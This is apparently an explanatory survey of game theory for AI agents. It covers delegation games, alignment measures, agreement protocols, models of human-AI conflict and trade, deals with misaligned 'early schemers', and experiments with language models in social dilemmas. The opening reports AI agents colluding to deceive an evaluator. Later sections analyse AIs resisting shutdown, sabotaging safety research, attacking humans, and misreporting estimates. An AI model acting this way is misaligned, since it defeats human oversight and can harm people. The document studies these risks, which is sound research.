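Agents with the same goal don't need a way to enforce their agreement. Duclaux and colleagues mention 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Ending its own run looks irrational for an agent that cares about its own success. But if the agents all wanted the same result, they were in a common-payoff game, and rewarding one for informing on another might have had no effect.

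Principals sometimes want their agents to cooperate. If two people's interests form a Prisoner's Dilemma and each has an obedient agent, each person gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1 when the agents can read each other's programs and cooperate. Whether to make agents more transparent to one another therefore depends on whom their cooperation would harm. It may also be hard to make agents transparent to people without making them transparent to one another. Duclaux and colleagues expect that tools for understanding how neural networks work internally will help AI models predict one another, so research meant to improve human oversight could also help the models collude.

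## What does it take for many agents to serve many people well?

When everyone has an agent, each person's result depends both on her own agent and on how the agents deal with one another. Sourbut and colleagues model this as a delegation game, in which each person, called a principal, has one agent and only the agents act. The game has two payoff tables. The agents' table determines what they do, and the principals' table shows how good the result is for each principal.

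In their example of two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beach road, the passengers have payoffs of their own:

| Routes (first car, second car) | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motorway, motorway** | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| **Motorway, beach road** | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| **Beach road, motorway** | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
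| **Beach road, beach road** | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

In the only equilibrium, both cars take the motorway, and the passengers average 2.5 when they could average 5. The first passenger would rather avoid a crowded motorway, so giving the first car its passenger's payoffs would fix the problem. That car would then take the beach road and leave the motorway to the other. But if the passengers had the same payoffs as the cars, both cars would already be perfectly loyal and the motorway would still be congested.

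### Four measures

Problems of control and cooperation can each come from what the agents want or from how good they are at getting it. Sourbut and colleagues therefore define four measures, each from 0 to 1, and prove that any one can change without changing the others.

*Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Payoffs have no fixed scale, so both sets must first be standardised. The worked example does this by shifting each player's payoffs so that their midpoint is 0, then dividing them by the largest. The first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −0.33 and −1, in the order of the table, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the largest difference between corresponding payoffs. For the first car, the largest difference is 1.33, so its score is 0.33. The second car scores 0.83.

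Using the largest difference keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can rate two players as completely opposed when they are only partly opposed. The general theory rules out such measures but allows straight-line distance, which depends only on the correlation between the two players' payoffs when the payoffs are centred on their averages.

*Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to its best response. Given the others' choices, the worst it could do scores 0 and the best scores 1. A car that takes the motorway 90% of the time scores 0.9.

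*Collective alignment* measures how close each agent's preferences are to the welfare of the whole group, with more weight on agents whose payoffs vary more. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. The cars score 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.625 for the passengers, because both like the same outcome best.

*Collective capability* is the fraction of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the highest possible welfare that the agents close. For the cars, that gap runs from 3 to 4, so if they can be relied on to average at least 3.5, they score 0.5. The score is the same whether they do so through promises, norms or reading each other's programs.

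### Where the principals' loss comes from

The principals' loss is the difference between the highest average payoff they could have had and the one they get. Sourbut and colleagues proved that it is at most

(4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂ᵢ*(1 − IA*ᵢ*) + *r*[(*w*<sub>0</sub> − *w*<sub>ε</sub>) + (1 − CC)(*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>)] + *R*

The first term is the loss from individual misalignment. Here *n* is the number of principals, IA*ᵢ* is the individual alignment of agent *i*, and *m̂ᵢ* is the size of its principal's standardised stake, the number her payoffs were divided by. *K* depends on how distance is measured and is 1 in the worked example.

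The bracket contains the agents' own losses, and *r* converts them into the principals' units. The agents' welfare is *w*<sub>0</sub> in their worst equilibrium and could fall to *w*<sub>ε</sub> if they make mistakes. Their highest possible welfare is *w*<sub>max</sub>, and CC is their collective capability. The last term, *R*, is the loss from poor calibration, which arises when the agents' payoffs give some principals more weight than they should have.

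For two fully capable cars that don't cooperate at all, the terms are as follows, with *r* set to 2/3 (the passengers' total stake divided by the cars'):

| Source of the loss | Contribution to the limit |
|---|---|
| **Individual misalignment** | 2.33 |
| **Individual mistakes** | 0 |
| **Failure to cooperate** | 0.67 |
| **Poor calibration** | 0.67 |
| **Total** | 3.67 |

The passengers' actual loss is 2.5. The second car is well aligned but still contributes 1 of the 2.33 from misalignment, because its passenger's payoffs vary three times as much as the other passenger's.

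Calibration is the least familiar of these ideas. Suppose two people, Row and Column, face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each person 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent has its principal's preferences, but the payoffs of Column's agent are ten times Column's own. If the agents cooperate perfectly, meaning that they maximise their own average payoff, Row's agent cooperates and Column's defects. The people then average 2.5, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, and Row gets 0, less than the 1 she would get if both agents defected.

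Sourbut and colleagues proved only that perfect alignment and perfect cooperation leave no room for a Pareto improvement among the principals. To guarantee the highest welfare, the ratio between a principal's stake and her agent's must also be the same for every pair. Their list of requirements for the measures shows that they had expected perfect alignment and perfect cooperation to guarantee this without the extra condition.

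An AI agent's payoffs may have no natural unit, so it isn't obvious what it means for them to be ten times as large. Sourbut and colleagues answer that the scale describes whose gains the agents favour when they settle on one of several efficient outcomes. The principals' instructions or the prices at which the agents trade could determine this, and neither has to be fair.

### Perfect control can still end badly

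Three proofs show that controlling each agent does little to guarantee good outcomes for people. The simplest uses an extreme Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each person gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one agent defects, the person it serves gets 1 and the other person gets 0. Perfectly loyal and capable agents both defect, and the people lose 98% of the range between the best and worst payoffs. More extreme payoffs bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

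The Traveller's Dilemma shows that such losses can persist even as the agents' interests converge. An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between $2 and $100. If the claims differ, it pays both owners the lower amount, plus $2 for the owner who claimed less and minus $2 for the other. If both claim $100, each gets $100, but an owner who claims $99 instead gets $101. The other then does better to claim $98, and the same reasoning continues down to $2, the only equilibrium. The two owners' payoffs never differ by more than $4, so they agree almost completely about which outcomes are good. As the range of possible claims grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1.

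The third proof shows that small mistakes by each agent can cause a large loss for both. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. If both choose A, each gets 100. If only one chooses A, that agent gets 1 and the other gets 0. If neither chooses A, an agent gets 0.9 for choosing B and 0 for choosing C. Each agent should therefore choose A, whatever it expects the other to do. But if both choose B, each gets 0.9 when it could have got 1 by switching to A alone. Each then has an individual capability of 0.9, even though both would have got 100 if they had both chosen A. Many games are less fragile, and the loss stays small if everything close to a best response leads to an outcome close to a true equilibrium.

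People may also have a reason to choose misaligned agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's point that someone can gain by leaving a negotiation to an agent with different incentives. Suppose two people can share $10 if their agents demand no more than that in total. If one person visibly commits to an agent that regards anything below $7 as worthless, a sensible opponent asks for $3. If both people do this, the demands add up to $14 and neither gets anything. The theorem takes the agents as given, so it doesn't cover this strategic choice of agents.

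### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how much welfare a group loses when its members each pursue their own interests. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the idea in 1999, and it inspired the measure of collective capability. The price of anarchy is usually defined as the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. That gives 4/3 for the cars, 3 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 10 for the high-low game, where the players' interests coincide completely but both choosing low is still an equilibrium.

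The price of anarchy is a ratio, so it depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes nobody's preferences but lowers the ratio from 3 to 2. The measure is most useful when payoffs have a natural zero, as profits do.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the price of anarchy to a market in which AI agents bid to answer users' prompts. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so agents bid below their value to make a profit. If one agent values a prompt at 10 and bids 7, another that values it at 8 can win with a bid of 7.5, and 2 units of welfare are lost. Trivedi and colleagues argue that such markets will often have several bidders whose values are close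 to the highest, because developers distil their best models into cheaper ones that perform similarly. An agent with close rivals can't safely bid far below its value, which limits the loss of welfare.

The rules agents operate under can matter more than the agents themselves. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) simulates five models that estimate the probability of an event from partly overlapping information. A standard scoring rule rewards each model for its own accuracy. When each model reports whatever maximises its own score, the group misses 20.3% of events, compared with 2.8% when the models report their initial beliefs. The price of anarchy, here the ratio of these two rates, is 7.25. It falls to 1 under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the effect of its report on the others.

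### Estimating the measures

Sourbut and colleagues also simulated delegation games with random payoffs and about ten outcomes each. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in a small game. Low collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when everything else was ideal.

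The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limit on the loss became less precise. Another set of simulations confirmed that principals can lose from poor calibration alone. However, the simulated games were random tables of numbers, unlike real interactions, and the main simulations left out mixed strategies because no practical method could find all the relevant ones.

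Anyone using the measures on real systems would have to estimate them from a limited number of observations. Alignment is the easier part to estimate, since an observer who knows what the agent and the principal each got in a sample of outcomes can get a reasonable estimate by comparing the two lists.

Capability depends on what the agents could have achieved but didn't. If an agent always performs at the same level, an observer can't tell how much better or worse it might have done. It is also hard to infer how agents would do alone from watching them only as a group, or how they would do as a group from watching them only alone. Sourbut and colleagues could derive only upper limits on capability, by assuming that payoffs are never negative and that the observer sees the agents both alone and together. If the two cars' average payoff ranged from 3 to 4, for example, their collective capability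 would be at most 3/4. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, the estimates of capability were much less accurate than those of alignment.

The comparison is too favourable to alignment, because it assumes that the observer can see the agents' payoffs, which nobody can read off a neural network. Inferring them from behaviour would require knowing how capable the agent is, since a loyal but clumsy agent can make the same choices as a skilful disloyal one.

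### How disagreement ends

A person and an agent may also disagree about which actions would serve her because they have different information. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who share a prior must have equal estimates of a probability if they both know each other's estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. This holds even if they formed their estimates from different evidence.

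An example shows how they reach that point. A machine has one of four equally likely faults, numbered 1 to 4, and faults 1 and 4 are dangerous. The actual fault is number 1. An AI agent's test narrows the fault to 1 or 2, so the agent puts the probability of danger at 1/2. A human's test rules out only fault 4, so she puts it at 1/3. Each knows how the other's test works but not its result.

The agent announces 1/2. The human learns nothing, since the agent would have said the same if its test had pointed to 3 or 4. She announces 1/3, which tells the agent that the fault isn't 4. The agent repeats 1/2. If its test had pointed to 3 or 4, it would now know that the fault was 3 and would say 0, so the human infers that the fault is 1 or 2. She changes her estimate to 1/2, and they agree, although neither has described any evidence.

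In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that people who share a prior can reach approximate agreement fairly quickly. The number of messages they need depends on how close and how reliable the agreement has to be, but not on how many states of the world are possible.

### How much communication agreement takes

People and AI systems may well not share a prior. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies *N* agents, some of them human, that have to agree on *M* tasks. Each task has up to *D* possible states and a function that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents agree if, on every task, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

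Nayebi describes a method that always works. The agents first exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's method. The number of messages grows no faster than

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²)

The seventh power assumes the worst network, a ring in which messages pass from neighbour to neighbour. The formula stays the same if agents send only a rough signal, such as "high", "medium" or "low". For two agents and one task, the formula reduces to *D* + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constants. The *D* is there because the agents start without a common prior, and the 1/(ε²δ²) comes from Aaronson's result.

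That price may look modest, since it only grows in proportion to the number of states. But the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact needed to describe the situation:

| Yes-or-no facts | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible states** | 1,024 | 1.0 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

A hundred such facts take up about as much computer memory as a dozen letters of text, but sending one message for each possible state would take 40 trillion years at a billion messages per second.

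Whether a better method could avoid this depends on which methods one allows. Nayebi proved that in the worst case every method needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to *MN*² log(1/ε), which doesn't depend on *D*. A second lower bound includes *D*: it is *MN*²[*D*ν + log(1/ε)], where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. But it covers only methods that construct a common prior in a particular way and in which no single bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. Nayebi considers these conditions natural, but a method that doesn't meet them might still avoid the growth with *D*.

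The *N*² in these bounds may overstate how much large groups need to communicate. The proof counts the bits for each pair of agents separately, but in a group of more than two, one agent could collect everyone's messages and pass on the result.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should choose a small set of objectives. The general bound supports this only if the number of values is astronomical. For two agents and one task, agreement to within a thousandth takes about 10 bits, again ignoring constants. A thousand tasks would take 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if every state has its own objective, which is the case Nayebi has in mind. In the worst case, agreeing on one task also doesn't help with the next, but someone who learns that a person values honesty at work can guess a good deal about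 what she expects at home.

### When the agents have limited computing power

These results assume that the agents calculate instantly. Nayebi also considers agents that can only evaluate particular states and draw samples from one another's beliefs. The proposed method may then take time exponential in the number of states. Suppose an observer must be unable to tell the agents' conversation from one between perfect reasoners. Even for two agents with a common prior and very loose standards of agreement, the formula then gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't show that the agents would need that long.

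A lower bound for sampling-based methods is more informative. If two agents differ only about an event with a one-in-a-million probability, they need on the order of a million samples to discover the difference. If the event's probability shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, the number of samples needed grows exponentially too.

Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking is inevitable across a large space of situations, because training will miss rare cases with high losses. The proof shows that sampling alone will miss such cases, but it doesn't model an agent that seeks them out. The step to reward hacking therefore needs a further assumption about what the agent wants or what its training has favoured. Even without that assumption, it is sound advice that testers should concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most harmful, since they can't cover all situations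 evenly.

### Is agreement the same as alignment?

The agents in this framework report their estimates honestly and want to agree. Nayebi defends these assumptions as a best case. If even perfectly rational, cooperative agents with unlimited computing power cannot reach agreement efficiently, then limited ability, noise and deception can only make it harder. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi concluded that anything inefficient under these ideal conditions is best avoided in practice.

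The defence works for the resources needed to reach agreement, but an agent may not need to agree with its principal to serve her well. It can follow her estimate without believing it, and she can communicate that estimate to within a thousandth in about 10 bits, however many states there are. Similarly, an agent in the off-switch game can propose an action and wait, without first settling every difference between its beliefs and hers.

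Agreement also doesn't ensure that anyone is right. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, a person sees one and an agent sees the other, and each has to estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once and have nothing further to discuss. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the coins matched.

The framework also gives every agent the same function for valuing states, so two agents can disagree about which state they are in but not about how good a given state would be. This makes the framework much better at describing differences in information than differences in goals. An agent could predict exactly how much its principal would value each outcome and still have no interest in bringing about the ones she likes. Since the agents in the framework have no payoffs of their own, they also have no reason to lie. But in the faulty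 machine example, an agent that wanted the human to keep the machine running could have announced 0 at its second turn, and the human would have concluded that the fault was the harmless number 3.

Honest agreement would not solve the problem that delegation games describe, because two people and their agents could agree on every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the agents would still defect.

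## Would humans and an AI with opposed goals have reason to keep the peace?

An AI system that has its own goals and can resist correction is a rival rather than a delegate, so people need to know whether they can live alongside it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, models the relationship as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". It considers only AI systems of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which could still lose an all-out conflict.

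### Why each side might strike first

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at any time. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%. The old system therefore has a reason to resist, like the agents in Omohundro's argument about shutdown. A limited attack would be risky for either side. For example, an AI that killed one executive to avoid being shut down would have to deal with governments. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that an attack by either side aims to disable the other permanently.

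Their payoffs are those of the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, multiplied by 1,000, with the AIs' payoff first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A successful attacker gains the resources that the other side would have used, but fighting destroys some of them, and it destroys the most when both sides attack. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect to be shut down.

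Nobody has measured these payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side's best response to being ignored would be to ignore the other, and peace would be an equilibrium without any change in the law. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and say they chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test of a remedy, but doesn't support their claim that conflict is the default.

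### Why protection from shutdown is not enough

One remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained. Humans could still make the AIs work, so they would choose between exploiting the AIs and leaving them alone. Suppose that when the AIs submit, the right raises their payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AIs then do better by submitting than by attacking (1,500 against 1,000), and the humans do better by exploiting the AIs than by leaving them alone (3,500 against 3,000).

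This peace is fragile. The right keeps the peace only if it gives the AIs more than 1,000 and leaves the humans more than 3,000, which is impossible if the two sides have only 3,999 to divide instead of 5,000. The humans would also gain by withdrawing the right later, and the AIs can foresee that.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it wished. A contract not to start a war would be worthless because the courts might not survive to enforce it, but courts can enforce small exchanges. Both sides gain from each exchange, whereas protection from shutdown helps the AIs only at the humans' expense.

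If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. As in other repeated games, the prospect of future gains can outweigh the temptation to defect. But Salib and Goldstein fix the attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it had to give back everything it had earned from trade. If it keeps those earnings, past exchanges make no difference, and each side must always expect at least 1,667 more to have reason to keep the peace.

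They also leave out discounting, which can make any number of exchanges insufficient. They think it would only increase the number required. If each exchange counts δ times as much as the one before, all future exchanges together are worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a payoff a year away must count at least 80% as much as one today. With one exchange a month, it must count more than 99% as much.

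Even when trade is worth more than attacking, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side does better by attacking first if it believes there is even about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other side will attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that chance would have to exceed five in six.

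Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while people could still exploit the AIs instead. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, so it would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise.

### Would an AI go on needing people?

Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that an AI could have reason to trade with people even if it could do every job better than they can. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use all its chips for something more valuable.

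This doesn't work if the AI is short of something people also need. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also answers only part of the objection. It shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but an AI considering an attack will compare trade with what it could take by force. Its losses in a fight then matter as much as the gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could keep those losses high by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than it would hurt people. They accept that neither incentive would restrain an AI powerful enough to win with almost no losses.

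### Why wars happen although they are wasteful

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two sides can't negotiate over how to divide what they are fighting about. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, starts from a situation where they can. Suppose two sides want a prize worth 1, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Each then expects 0.4 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. Both can also gain from a deal when one side is stronger. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 0.8 from war and its opponent expects 0, so both would prefer to divide the prize 0.9 to 0.1.

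Fearon considered three reasons why the sides might still fail to agree: they may have private information, they may be unable to divide what they want, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. He thought that prizes that truly can't be divided were rare.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the theory to AI. If both sides believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from war, and no division of the prize can give both that much. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its own strength. Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually severe between humans and AIs. A score on an AI benchmark doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people may also assume that a machine could never beat them.

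Goldstein also fears that such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. AIs may have neither, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

### When one side is growing stronger

Private information isn't necessary for war. Two sides that agree exactly on their chances may still fight if those chances are changing.

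Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps both prizes. Each side again loses 0.1 if they fight. The humans have a 90% chance of winning now but only 10% in the second period. If they fight now, they expect 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. If they keep the peace, they get at most the whole first prize. In the second period, the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war, so it won't accept less, and the humans get at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the humans, so they fight.

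Yet both sides would prefer a deal that gave the humans 1.8 over the two periods and the AI 0.2, since the AI expects only 0.1 from a war now. The AI would promise to accept 0.2 in the second period. But when that period came, it would do better to demand 0.8, and nothing could make it keep its promise.

| Humans' chance of winning, now and later | Value to humans of fighting now | Most that humans can get from peace |
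|---|---|---|
| **0.9, then 0.1** | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| **0.7, then 0.3** | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| **0.7, then 0.1** | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Peace is possible when the shift in power is smaller, as the second row shows. But it also depends on how long the future is. If there is a third period in which the humans' chance is still 0.3, fighting at the start is worth 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2 and peace is worth at most 1.7, so the humans would attack. A longer future can favour war when the two sides are only dividing a fixed prize, because the winner keeps the prize for longer. In Salib and Goldstein's model, by contrast, a longer future favours peace because there is more trade to look forward to.

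Sufficiently valuable trade can make up for a shift in power. In the first row, the humans would have a reason to keep the peace if trade added more than 0.25 per period to each side's payoff.

Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, one historical case of a state acting before a rival grew stronger. Goldstein expects power to shift towards AIs as developers use more data and computing power. The shift could be sudden if new abilities appear without warning or AIs begin to improve themselves. Sudden shifts are especially dangerous because they leave less time to adjust a bargain step by step. Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein's main remedies are to measure AI capabilities better and to limit how fast they grow.

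### Could rights make the danger worse?

An AI with property could buy computing power, political influence or weapons. The last two rows of the table show how this could give humans a reason to fight now. If an AI's wealth reduced the humans' later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.1, peace would be worth at most 1.2 to them, plus any gains from trade, while fighting now would be worth 1.3. Peace would be better for them only if trade added more than 0.05 per period.

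Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs of moderate power would attack as soon as they could if they had no rights, so in the worst case granting rights only postpones the conflict. They concede that a postponed conflict could be worse if the AI meanwhile became certain to win. Their reply also depends on the payoffs they assumed. If peace was already possible without rights, granting them could create a new danger.

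To reduce the risk, they would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and would give AIs no right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Once an AI owns something, a court can fine it for breaking such rules. The fines would have to reflect how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

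Other proposals don't require new rights. In June 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposed paying AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over. Such an AI can expect its developers to replace it soon with a more capable system, which may have different goals. Like the humans in the two-period example, the AI stands to lose power, so it and its developers share an interest in stopping the later system from taking over.

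The developer would pay the AI to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of it would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept the agreement.

How much an AI would demand in exchange for peace depends on what it could expect to get without a deal. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount, and believes there is a 50% chance that the humans will hand over what they promise. If it has a 1% chance of taking over everything, an offer of 3% of all resources is enough, because the offer is worth 1.5% to it. If its chance of taking over is 40%, the offer has to exceed 80%.

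*Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs to prefer a small, safe gain to a gamble on a larger one, so that even misaligned AIs would often accept payment not to rebel. For example, if an AI values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, a 25% chance of getting everything is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 6.25%. But the payment has to be nearly certain, because otherwise accepting the deal would also be a gamble.

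Redwood Research considers the credibility of human promises the main obstacle. Humans have broken many promises, and developers already train AIs on invented facts. An AI may also forget a negotiation that the humans remember, so it takes a risk by revealing anything. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* says that AIs are in a very vulnerable position when judging what people tell them, and argues for limits on lying to them. The foundation is meant to help, since the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company.

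*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that there are serious obstacles besides credibility. No company has the authority to promise a share of humanity's future. If AI progresses very quickly, there may be little time to make a deal between when developers can control an AI without one and when it is too powerful to accept one. The AI's promises are also hard to verify, especially a promise not to attempt a takeover. The post therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon, such as paying an AI for evidence of its misalignment that developers can check immediately.

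## Do AI agents behave as the games predict?

The models of war and trade, like all the others so far, predict an agent's actions from its payoffs. These predictions are hard to test on language models, whose payoffs nobody can observe directly. Experimenters usually state the payoffs in the prompt, or set a task with an obvious measure of success, and then compare the language model's choices with those a rational player with that goal would make. If the choices differ, the language model may be reasoning badly or pursuing a different goal.

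### Programs that language models write

In theory, players whose programs can read each other can cooperate even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) examined whether language models can understand and write such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was a meaningless string.

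The researchers then had pairs of agents write programs to play for them. All the agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2. In each stage, the programs played ten rounds, and then each agent could read the other's code and rewrite its own. Each run had ten stages, and each pairing had ten runs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

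Agents of all three kinds generally earned most against the cooperative ones. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit their opponents, but didn't do much better than them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage and ended up as variants of tit for tat. They also analysed the opponent's code much less after the first stage and relied on its past moves instead. The cooperation therefore seems to have come more from repeated play than from transparency.

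Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen in a population where instructions that earn higher payoffs spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on the cooperative instruction or the deceptive one, but not on plain payoff maximisation. In a second game, players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Payoff maximisation always won in this game. The calculation compares only three instructions, so it doesn't establish a true program equilibrium.

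### Repeated games and bargaining

Developers have since replaced all these models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reported tests of 25 newer and older models from seven companies on 38 games. The models played alike, and roughly as theory predicts, in games of competition and coordination. For example, they bid truthfully in auctions where that is the best strategy.

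They differed enormously in how often they cooperated. People cooperate in about 37% of single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, and contribute about 38% of their money in public goods games, where contributions to a common pot benefit everyone. That puts people near the middle of the models' range, as these three models illustrate:

| Share of cooperative moves | Overall | Round 1 of 10 | Round 10 of 10 |
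|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | under 2.7% | under 2.7% |

The game had a known length of ten rounds, so backward induction predicts defection throughout. GPT-5 Nano came closest to this, but constant defection is a good strategy only against players who would defect anyway. Against tit for tat, with the usual payoffs, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, constant cooperation earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds before defecting in the last earns 32. Gemini 3 Pro's play resembled the last of these strategies, which suits a player who expects others to reciprocate.

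Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the final round, where defecting always earns more. People cooperate in the final round only 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may instead not apply backward induction. Defecting in the final round doesn't require backward induction, though, since a player only has to notice that no round follows.

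In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and if the other, the responder, refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money would accept almost any offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer very little. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, while people offer about 40% on average. These offers can still maximise the proposer's payoff if the responder is likely to reject unfair ones. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less when bargaining.

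These results may not hold for later versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played a repeated dilemma. These models responded more strongly to the opponent's strategy than older models without explicit reasoning did, though they again differed in the last round. When the experimenters changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always best, all three cooperated every time, which the older models had not done. Newer models therefore seem to understand the payoffs well, so their departures from theory are less likely to be simple mistakes.

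### When every agent reasons alike

Understanding the game can be a disadvantage if everyone understands it in the same way. When drivers choose between two roads, the journey times should even out, because anyone on the slower road gains by switching. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that the times can fail to even out.

In the experiment, 240 people and some AI agents got the same warning about other drivers. The agents expected others to crowd onto the emptier road, so they all avoided it. The road stayed empty, and any one of them would have gained by taking it. More than half of the people (129) averaged less than an hour per journey, but none of the agents did. In one kind of mixed group, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80.

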